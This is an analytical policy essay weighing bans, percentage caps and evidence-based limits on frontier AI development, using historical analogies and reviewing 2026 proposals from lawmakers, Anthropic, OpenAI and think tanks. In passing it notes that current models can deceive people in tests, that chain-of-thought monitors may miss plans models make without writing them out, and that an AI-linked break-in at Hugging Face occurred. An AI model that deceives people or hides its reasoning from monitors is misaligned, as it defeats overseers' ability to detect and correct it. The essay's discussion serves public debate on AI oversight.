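In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered why the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas in battle. They could have used it only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have suited both sides better than no gas at all. But the two sides could hardly negotiate, so each would have had to guess which limit the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint. "No gas" was the one rule that each side could expect the other to think of.

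Violations of a ban are also easy to see. If gas is banned, the first gas shell is a breach. Under a limit of 1,000 gas shells a month, one side can't tell from the first shell whether the other will keep to the limit, and by the time the count reaches 1,000 they may disagree about it.

AI policy has the same problem. People can dispute the number in almost every limit, from the proposed caps of 15% and 10% on capabilities research to Amodei's waiting period. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called that wait "too fast", Common Dreams reported. Each number is defensible, but companies can lobby every year to change it. A ban on letting AI build its successors without people would not give them a number to raise.

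The history of poison gas shows the limits of this argument. Italy had ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, but used gas in Ethiopia anyway in 1935. Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind. In Europe during the Second World War, each side knew that the other could, so the simple ban probably held partly because both sides feared retaliation. A company or country deciding whether to break an AI ban would also consider what anyone could do in response.

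The United States used tear gas in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The ban on gas was still total, but people now disagreed about what counted as gas. That is a smaller dispute than one over how many gas shells each side may fire. Countries eventually settled it in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. A ban on self-improving AI would face similar borderline cases, such as a system that does nearly all the research while one engineer approves each step. It is hard to know whether lawmakers can define either self-improvement or "superintelligence" in a way that holds up.

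### Cheaper enforcement

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, economists at Harvard, argued in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001) that governments often prefer direct restrictions to taxes because breaches are easier to catch. If a town tries to reduce Sunday trading by taxing Sunday sales, inspectors have to work out what each shop sold and whether it paid. If the town bans Sunday trading, an open shop is enough evidence, and any passer-by or rival shopkeeper can report it.

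The argument compares direct restrictions with taxes. Since a cap is also a direct restriction, the argument does not show that a ban beats a cap. But the same reasoning counts against caps that require officials to total a company's activity. To enforce a limit on capabilities research, an auditor has to classify every job on a company's chips and add them up. To enforce a ban on training any model above a certain size, the auditor has to find only one run that is too big.

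A ban is easier to enforce than a cap only if people can't hide violations behind legal activity. After the Second World War, whaling countries agreed on catch limits and banned hunting of some species. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) reports that Soviet fleets killed nearly 180,000 whales without declaring them, including some from the protected species. That ban was no easier to enforce than the catch limits, because the ships had a legal reason to be at sea and only their crews saw what they killed. The illegal hunting largely stopped when international observers went aboard in 1972.

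An AI company under a ban on AI self-improvement would still employ researchers, train models and use AI to write code, so the forbidden work would look much like the permitted work. A ban on a practice that stands out, such as a single enormous training run, would probably be much cheaper to enforce.

### When no amount is acceptable

Some acts are wrong each time someone does them, so it makes no sense to require only a percentage reduction. The United Nations Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even in war, and a government cannot defend itself by showing that it tortured half as many people as last year. This is the strongest reason to ban an act that itself wrongs someone. It is harder to apply to AI, because training a model does not in itself injure anyone. Training may expose everyone to a risk they never agreed to, but so does driving a car. We allow driving because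 the risk from each trip is small, so applying this argument to AI requires some estimate of how large the risk is.

The possibility of irreversible harm is a separate reason for a ban. If a refinery adds too much lead to gasoline this year, the government can make it add less next year, but nobody can correct a mistake that causes human extinction. Regulators then have to consider the chance that the disaster happens even once, and how much a cap reduces that chance depends on how dangerous each attempt is.

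Suppose that companies plan 100 training runs of a risky kind and a cap allows only 50. If each run has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the cap reduces the chance of at least one disaster from 99% to 92%, so only a ban would help much. If each run has a 0.1% chance, the cap nearly halves the risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%. So people who think each run is very dangerous should want a ban, and people who think each is slightly dangerous could reasonably accept a cap.

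People working on AI disagree about the risk. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

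Delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die waiting for a cure that a more capable model would have found two years earlier. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will still give priority to preventing it, since it would kill those patients and everyone else. But the argument from irreversibility is not enough to decide the question without some estimate of both dangers.

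### The proposals to ban superintelligence or self-improving AI

By December 2026, two American politicians had published plans for laws of this kind and a third had described one. Campaigners had proposed others, but none of these laws was in force.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the ban | Building, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | Permanently |
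| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the pause | Training or modifying models above a compute threshold, and releasing new ones | Until a new federal department is fully staffed and has made safety rules |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| Future of Life Institute's call | Companies' use of recursive self-improvement, which governments would press them to limit | Until researchers have made it safe |
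| January 2026 cut-off | Use of any later model for AI research | Until lawmakers change the date |

The first is the bill from Sanders and Casar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that its text defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The definition narrowed during September. Their announcement of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That version might have reached models much closer to those already on sale.

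The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that show these traits, but Stan says the sponsors' summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. This difference matters because today's models can already deceive people in tests, so a strict ban would immediately cover them.

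The pause would probably matter more than the permanent ban in the first few years, since superintelligence does not yet exist. The pause would apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust each year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose a systemic risk, and companies had passed it many times by 2025. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning these models during the pause (fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a finished model), and from releasing any they had not already released. Read literally, that would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

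Nobody can say how long the pause would last, because it would end when officials had hired staff and written rules. A government could extend it by hiring slowly or shorten it by rushing through weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need the department's permission to build or sell advanced models and its approval before releasing each one.

People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve permanently. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Officials may find the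 power to disconnect or disable a system the easiest to use, because a government that depends on a company's models would hesitate to dissolve the company.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both were still in committee in December. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause and a ban on the first day. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Senate procedure would still be an obstacle and that some Democrats may balk at 20-year sentences. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", could veto any bill that passed.

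Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, described a narrower ban in September. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that it would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. An agency could later approve this work, so the prohibition is closer to a licence with a long wait than to a permanent ban. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. The same agency would license the training and release of leading models, and independent auditors would work inside the companies.

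Khanna has also called for a global pause on self-improving AI and on artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities. He repeated the call at a hearing in early December. But he said a comprehensive treaty would "not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

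The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked for something quicker and looser. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), wrote in *We must pressure AI companies* that countries should press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He was repeating a request from the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk. The statement has no legal force, and "limit" would allow some self-improvement without specifying how much. The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre had gone further in *How to not build AGI* (2025), which argued that governments should prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, with definitions "as crisp as possible", and manage other powerful AI through strong institutions.

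The remaining proposal would forbid companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Because the rule uses a date instead of a definition of danger, an auditor would need to know only which model did the work and when the company made it. Companies could keep using older models, but they could also try to improve one and call it the same model, so the rule would have to say how much retraining makes a model new. A fixed date also becomes stricter every year, unlike a deployment lag, which lets companies use newer models as time passes.

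Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an alternative to bans and caps. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the break-in at Hugging Face began.

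### The safe uses that a ban forbids

The best general objection to bans is that they also forbid the safe and useful instances of a practice. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, replied that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The Alliance for Secure AI, which fears superintelligence, praised the sponsors but also thought the bill went too far and called for "a more measured approach". A ban on using new models for AI research would be more awkward, because it would also stop safety researchers from using the best tools available unless lawmakers exempted them.

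Bans can go badly. In the spring of 2021, Sri Lanka's government banned imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in an attempt to make the whole country farm organically. Ted Nordhaus and Saloni Shah report in *In Sri Lanka, Organic Farming Went Catastrophically Wrong* (2022) that rice production fell by 20% in the first six months. The government abandoned most of the policy that November. The comparison with the earlier bans is not exact, because much of the loss came from the lack of fertiliser. But the earlier bans removed only a few products for which farmers had substitutes, while Sri Lanka's removed nearly everything at once.

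Supporters of a targeted ban can therefore reply that the objection applies mostly to bans that are too broad. Casar says that his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Doctors and chemists could keep using models already on sale, and companies could keep building systems below the threshold. Lawmakers can also write exceptions. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty against long-lasting pollutants, restricts the insecticide DDT worldwide but lets countries use it against malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

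That reply works better for a ban on full self-improvement than for the pause. Companies now sell many useful products built on models above 10²⁵ calculations, and they could not improve any of them during the pause. The reply also works less well if only the forbidden systems can provide the benefits people want. Nobody knows whether curing a particular disease would take a superintelligence or just better use of ordinary models.

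Even a well-written ban will block some harmless uses, but it can still be worth having. Suppose companies want to use a practice 100 times. Ten of those uses would each do 50 units of harm, and the other 90 would each do 4 units of good. A ban prevents 500 units of harm and gives up 360 units of good, so it is better than allowing everything. If only five uses were harmful, a ban would prevent 250 units of harm and give up 380 units of good, so the government should allow the practice.

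But if someone could tell the ten harmful uses from the other 90 in advance, the government could stop just those ten and keep all 360 units of good. The objection to a ban is therefore much weaker when companies and regulators can't reliably tell them apart.

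## The case for limits that depend on evidence of safety

A ban blocks even the safe uses of a practice because regulators can't identify them in advance. Supporters of a third approach would require each company to show that its own use is safe enough before going ahead. Britain has regulated nuclear power stations and oil platforms roughly this way for decades, and in November 2026 leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a version for AI.

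### Three bands of risk

HSE published its test of tolerable risk for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to the other industries it regulates in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The test starts from the annual chance that an activity will kill a particular person exposed to it.

| Band | Yearly chance of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | More than 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
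| Tolerable | From there down to 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep up ordinary precautions |

An English court explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when a tunnel collapsed. The court held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes, so a cost slightly higher than the benefit does not excuse leaving it out.

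Suppose a plant employs 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying there in a year, so on average one worker dies every five years. New ventilation would halve the risk and prevent one death every ten years. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, which makes the ventilation worth £100,000 a year. If it cost £150,000 a year, the employer would probably still have to install it. If it cost £2 million a year, the employer could probably refuse. But if each worker's chance of dying were 1 in 500, the employer would have to reduce the risk or close the plant, whatever the cost.

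The framework therefore comes close to banning the highest risks and requires reductions below that level. Unlike the reductions under a percentage cap, these differ from plant to plant. A rule requiring every plant to halve its risk would demand the same proportional cut from a plant at 1 in 900,000 as from one at 1 in 1,100, even if the first had no useful precautions left to take and the second had barely started taking them.

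Britain's offshore oil rules also put the burden of proof on the operator. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, the government required operators to write a safety case for each installation and have the Health and Safety Executive accept it before operating. The company, which knows the platform best, has to argue that it is safe, and officials look for flaws in the argument, whereas under a cap or a ban officials have to work out for themselves where the danger lies.

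Someone still has to estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers can start from long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there are no similar records for estimating the chance that an AI system escapes human control. A person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in a given year would put it 100 times above HSE's limit for the public. A person who thinks the chance is one in ten million would ask only for ordinary precautions. Both can use the bands to work out what follows from their own estimate, but not to settle whose estimate is right.

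### Amodei's outline of a law

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it should not be treated as fixed. If he is right, a rule that ignores how companies differ in these practices leaves out most of what determines the risk.

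He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new leading model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

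This goes further than his June proposal. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he then compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they ship. An inspection before release would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face attack, but a check before internal use might have caught it.

The part of the outline that drew the most attention is a waiting period. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants this rule to draw a line between routine uses of AI and full self-improvement, which he thinks no company should allow. He does not want to stop the routine uses, such as writing code to filter training data, which companies have relied on for a long time.

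This short deployment lag would give evaluators time to collect evidence before the new model starts to change the next one. The wait would depend on that evidence only because the agency could extend it based on the evaluators' findings. Otherwise, a model that does well in every test would wait as long as one that does badly.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to the text quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* confirms the figure and adds that the company may raise it. Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment, and no law requires it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from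 the independent blog Tech Trenches, points out that the rule exempts safety, security and alignment work, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities research. Companies would be tempted to relabel capabilities research as exempt work, as they would under a compute cap.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much delay these waits would cause:

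| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The group wants a longer wait but still sees some value in Anthropic's 14 days, partly as practice.

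Yoon considers the waits "too fast". He told TechCrunch, in remarks reported by Common Dreams, that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement under them, and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. An agency could lengthen the wait, but it would need to know when to do so, and companies may produce new generations of models faster than evaluators can study them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its investigation of the July attack on 26 August, about six weeks after the event. Fourteen days therefore looks too short to learn much about a new model's behaviour, while 60 to 90 days might be enough for an investigation of that size.

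Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had pictured Amodei's September proposal as slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading the new essay he changed the 50 to 85. He wants the car to stop. The driver can't see the edge, and a limit that depends on evidence helps only if some warning comes first.

Some people doubt that Anthropic will fight for the law its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on AI law, agreed with many of the proposals but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying, Common Dreams reported. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei says in the new essay that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities,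 so Anthropic's lobbying in the next Congress should test that promise.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

A week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on something that every developer already measures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts with how companies build models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents and code. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, turn that ability into useful behaviour.

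Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, and lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model seems to be choosing between at each step. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, the same as for guessing a coin toss. If it always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4.

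Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the results and change the sign. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 90% gives 0.11, and 1% gives 4.6, so confident wrong predictions increase the loss sharply.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the OpenAI values that Pachocki published. The table converts them into perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses the natural logarithm, as is standard.

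| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet identify |

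Between GPT-3.5 and the model that made the mathematical discoveries, the typical probability given to the right token rose only from 37% to 47%. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear next.

He argues for a limit on loss because it could stop a company before its model gained a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of, whereas legislators have to name an ability to ban it. Developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to go below it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the programs that monitor a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit. He thinks this is urgent because AI could help researchers make a rush of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

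A loss limit would also catch gains in training efficiency, which a compute cap misses. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a better model, with a lower loss, using the same amount of compute. A METR employee speaking for himself made this point in reply to the proposal, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. But Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also did not settle how to measure the safety milestone or who would check it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until developers settle these questions, they can all support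 the principle without committing to a specific limit.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's own list of the measure's weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Companies use different test data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Part of any text is impossible to predict, and no one knows how much. As models approach the lowest possible loss, their loss will fall more slowly, even though each small fall may bring a larger jump in ability. Evenly spaced limits of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 could therefore allow a bigger increase in danger at each step.

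The measure's most serious weakness is that it covers only pretraining. A model that reasons at length before it answers can be far more capable than one that doesn't, even if the two have the same loss. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while most of the company's progress came from later training and reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below GPT-4's loss, they could still have made most of that progress.

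A company could also change its score without changing its model much. Models split text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are usually harder to predict. A company close to the limit could use longer tokens and report a higher, safer-looking loss. Regulators could prevent this by measuring loss per letter on the same secret documents for every company, but each company would then have to let an outsider run the test.

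In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company by publishing its own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but said that a limit based on it had drawbacks that a complete system would have to offset. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies may not be far apart.

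There is also evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring, the safeguard developers now rely on, weakens as loss falls. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects results showing that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. A program that reads a model's chain of thought may miss plans the model makes without writing them down. This is a correlation, but it supports Pachocki's idea of tying the limit to better monitoring, since the monitors would be getting weaker as the models became more capable.

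### Thresholds that move resources

Under IFP's proposal, companies that cross a threshold would move compute and staff out of the riskiest automated research. The proposal is meant to appeal both to people who expect AI research to speed up wildly once AI does most of it and to people who expect progress to continue as before. Under a cap, both groups give something up now, while a threshold would bind companies only if the first group turned out to be right.

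Companies could use the freed compute and staff to serve customers and to do research that made further automation safer, including work on society's defences. IFP says progress under such a rule might still be much faster than today's. For now it recommends only preparation, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. It wants early measures to be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, and to avoid penalising the more careful companies and countries.

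Someone must decide when a company has crossed the threshold, and the measurements already conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests suggested its recent models had set a new, steeper trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If the law's threshold had been a clear speed-up in progress, only Anthropic's tests would have triggered it. The threshold would also have to come early enough to leave time for the shift.

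IFP also argues that if the country has no plan when something goes wrong, politicians would probably resort to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also block useful services. That is plausible, but a plan whose thresholds nobody has set yet would not help much in an emergency.

### Can anyone write a sound safety case?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Alek Westover, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of this whole approach. Westover imagines a magic box that can always tell whether using a model in a certain way would directly cause harm. Even with the box, he thinks it would be a mistake to block only the uses that would.

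One reason to slow down early is that a company close to building a dangerous model already has most of the recipe, which spies could steal before the company deploys anything. Another is that stopping takes time, so a company should not wait until the danger is near to begin. He also thinks that foreign governments would find it hard to trust a company that promises to stop later, while a company that slows down now shows it is serious by giving something up. Finally, if regulators act only on what models do when companies use or test them, companies have a reason to test them less.

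Some of this applies only to rules about deployment. Amodei's outline would also cover training and include security in the risk assessment, so officials could in principle block a training run because the company might not be able to protect the resulting model. But they would still decide model by model, and Westover doubts that they could decide well.

His deeper objection is that the magic box doesn't exist, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case, even in theory, that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve projects, and dangerous ones would go ahead "with a stamp of approval". Without clear standards, auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

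The system might approve too much, or it might pause AI for too long, which he lists as a smaller problem. Both could happen for the same reason. If nobody can write a sound safety case, a strict auditor will reject every one, turning the rule into a ban with no end date, while a lenient auditor will accept weak ones, leaving the rule with no effect. Offshore regulators avoid this choice because engineers mostly agree on how to show that a fire wall will hold.

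Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries about companies that obey only the letter of the rule. He values the risk reports that the leading companies already publish, because they often contain embarrassing facts. But he can't see how a law could specify a report that would be hard for a company determined to cheat to fake. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its own safety policy alongside it.

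Lifland, who works with Westover, nevertheless supports risk assessments, outside testing and the government's power to block models. He accepts that officials will make disputed judgements because the science is so weak, but he trusts them more than companies judging their own products. He objects to relying on these judgements to set the pace when a cap on compute is available.

### Caps and bans that ignore new evidence

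Defenders of conditional limits reply that caps and bans don't adjust to new evidence. A 15% cap on capabilities research would stay at 15% whether researchers found a reliable way to detect deceptive models or discovered that their present methods didn't work. Leicht describes pacing as speeding up when people are comfortable with security and society's defences, and slowing down when further progress would overwhelm institutions.

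Leicht considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, which could happen if rivals had caught up. Amodei adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI. If a government paused AI for three years and researchers solved the monitoring problem after one, a limit tied to that milestone would end two years earlier than the pause.

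Supporters of caps can answer that officials can change a cap when the evidence changes. Calero's cap, for example, rises for a company with an approved safety case. Westover would also invest in a science of risk assessment, but he would slow companies down first. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and a series of security failures have already shown that full speed is unsafe.

Both sides therefore want evidence to guide the pace, but they disagree about what companies may do while it is missing. An oil company may not operate its platform without an accepted safety case, and if governments applied that rule strictly to powerful AI today, the rule would begin as a pause. Under Amodei's general blocking power, a company could proceed unless officials judged the risk unacceptable, although his capability thresholds would shift the burden of proof to the company once a model crossed one of them.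 Pachocki's limits would put that burden on developers from the start, but would take effect only when developers reached a number that nobody has chosen yet.

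## Does an overall cut reach the most dangerous uses?

People under a percentage cap usually start by giving up the uses that cost least to end. The cap therefore reaches the most dangerous uses only if they are cheap to end or if the regulator's indicator counts them so heavily that keeping them becomes expensive.

### What people give up first

Suppose a farmer earns €5 from each ordinary spraying and €100 from each dangerous one. If a cap limits the number of sprayings, the farmer drops the ordinary ones first. If the regulator instead caps points, counting an ordinary spraying as 1 point and a dangerous one as 10, dropping ordinary sprayings costs the farmer €5 a point and dropping dangerous ones costs €10 a point, so the farmer still drops the ordinary ones first. The farmer drops the dangerous ones first only if each counts for more than 20 points, because each earns 20 times as much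 as an ordinary one.

The correct weight depends on harm, not profit. If a dangerous spraying does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, it should count for 100 points, and the farmer will stop it first. If it does ten times as much harm, it should count for 10 points, and the farmer will keep it. Many economists would accept that result because the dangerous spraying then does less harm per euro earned than an ordinary one. Someone who thinks no profit could justify the harm would want a ban.

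### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

Coal contains sulphur, and burning it releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. In 1990 the US Congress set a cap on power plants' emissions that would fall to 8.95 million tons a year by 2010, about half of what they had emitted in 1980. Plants could trade permits, each allowing one ton of emissions.

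Byron Swift found in *Allowance Trading and SO2 Hot Spots* (2000) that the largest plants made the largest cuts, although critics had feared that the dirtiest plants would buy permits and carry on as before. The main reason is that a scrubber, which removes sulphur from a plant's exhaust, costs a lot to build however much sulphur passes through it. Suppose a scrubber costs $30 million a year and removes 90% of the sulphur dioxide. At a plant that emits 100,000 tons a year, each ton removed costs $333. At a plant of the same size that burns cleaner coal and emits 20,000 tons, each ton costs $1,667. The dirtiest plants, where cuts mattered most, could therefore make them at the lowest cost per ton.

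Congress placed some limits on the market. From 1995 to 1999, the cap applied mainly to 110 plants that the law named because of their size and high emissions. It reached most other fossil-fuel plants only in 2000. Separate limits on local air quality also stayed in force, so a plant could not use permits to exceed them.

Economists disagree about whether trading moved pollution to worse places. In *Environmental Effects of SO2 Trading and Banking* (1999), Dallas Burtraw and Erin Mansur used a model to forecast that trading would produce health benefits worth about $125 million in 2005 and slightly reduce the sulphur falling on the Northeast. Evan Ringquist's *Trading Equity for Efficiency in Environmental Protection?* (2011) found that trading had concentrated emissions in poorly educated communities, but not in black or Hispanic ones.

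The most worrying result comes from Ron Chan, Maureen Cropper and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*. They compared actual emissions in 2002 with what each plant would have emitted if it had used only its own permits. Trading increased health damage by about $2.4 billion, mostly because plants in the less populated West sold permits to plants in the East, where more people lived downwind. They estimated that the programme saved the industry only about $210 million that year compared with a uniform emissions standard. These figures depend on how researchers model the wind and value a life, but the gap is large. Their result probably deserves more weight than the earlier forecast because they used observed emissions.

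The sulphur dioxide trading programme greatly reduced pollution. But its permits counted tons, while the harm depended on how many people breathed the pollution, so trades could move emissions to places where they did more harm. A cap without trading would have avoided this problem. Tons of sulphur dioxide were a less accurate measure of harm than grams of lead in petrol.

### How the EU recorded a fall in pesticide risk

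Pesticides differ from one another far more than tons of sulphur dioxide do. In 2020 the European Union set a target of halving the use and risk of chemical pesticides by 2030, from the 2015–2017 average. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that the EU had already met the target, because use and risk had fallen by 58% by 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission welcomes progress towards pesticide reduction targets* (2025).

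Pesticide sales fell by much less than 58%. Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office, put them at about 292,000 tonnes in 2023, the lowest since its records began in 2011. Swissinfo's *Eurostat contradice a la Comisión Europea* reports a calculation by the campaign group PAN Europe that sales fell by only about 5% between the start of the 2010s and 2020–2024. Deutsche Welle's analysis, published in LatestLY's *The EU is Failing to Cut Pesticide Use* (2026), found that sales rose 8% in 2024, which left them 14% below their 2015 level.

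The Commission's figure comes from a risk-weighted indicator called the Harmonised Risk Indicator 1, or HRI1. It sorts the active substances in pesticides into four groups, multiplies the weight sold in each group by a fixed number and adds up the results. The German Environment Agency's *Misleading calculation* lists the numbers:

| Group | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Low-risk substances | 1 |
| Other approved substances | 8 |
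| Candidates for substitution (approved, but hazardous enough that regulators want replacements) | 16 |
| Substances the EU no longer approves | 64 |

The last group distorts the indicator because when a substance loses its approval, officials recalculate all the earlier years as if it had always counted for 64. Suppose farmers buy 1,000 tonnes of ordinary approved pesticides every year, so the indicator is steady at 8,000. The EU then withdraws a product that made up 100 of those tonnes, and farmers replace it with 100 tonnes of another ordinary approved product. The indicator for this year is still 8,000, but the indicator for the baseline year rises to 900 × 8 + 100 × 64 = 13,600, so the official measure of risk has fallen by 41%. Farmers are still using the same amount of pesticide, and if the new product is as dangerous as the old one, the real risk has not changed.

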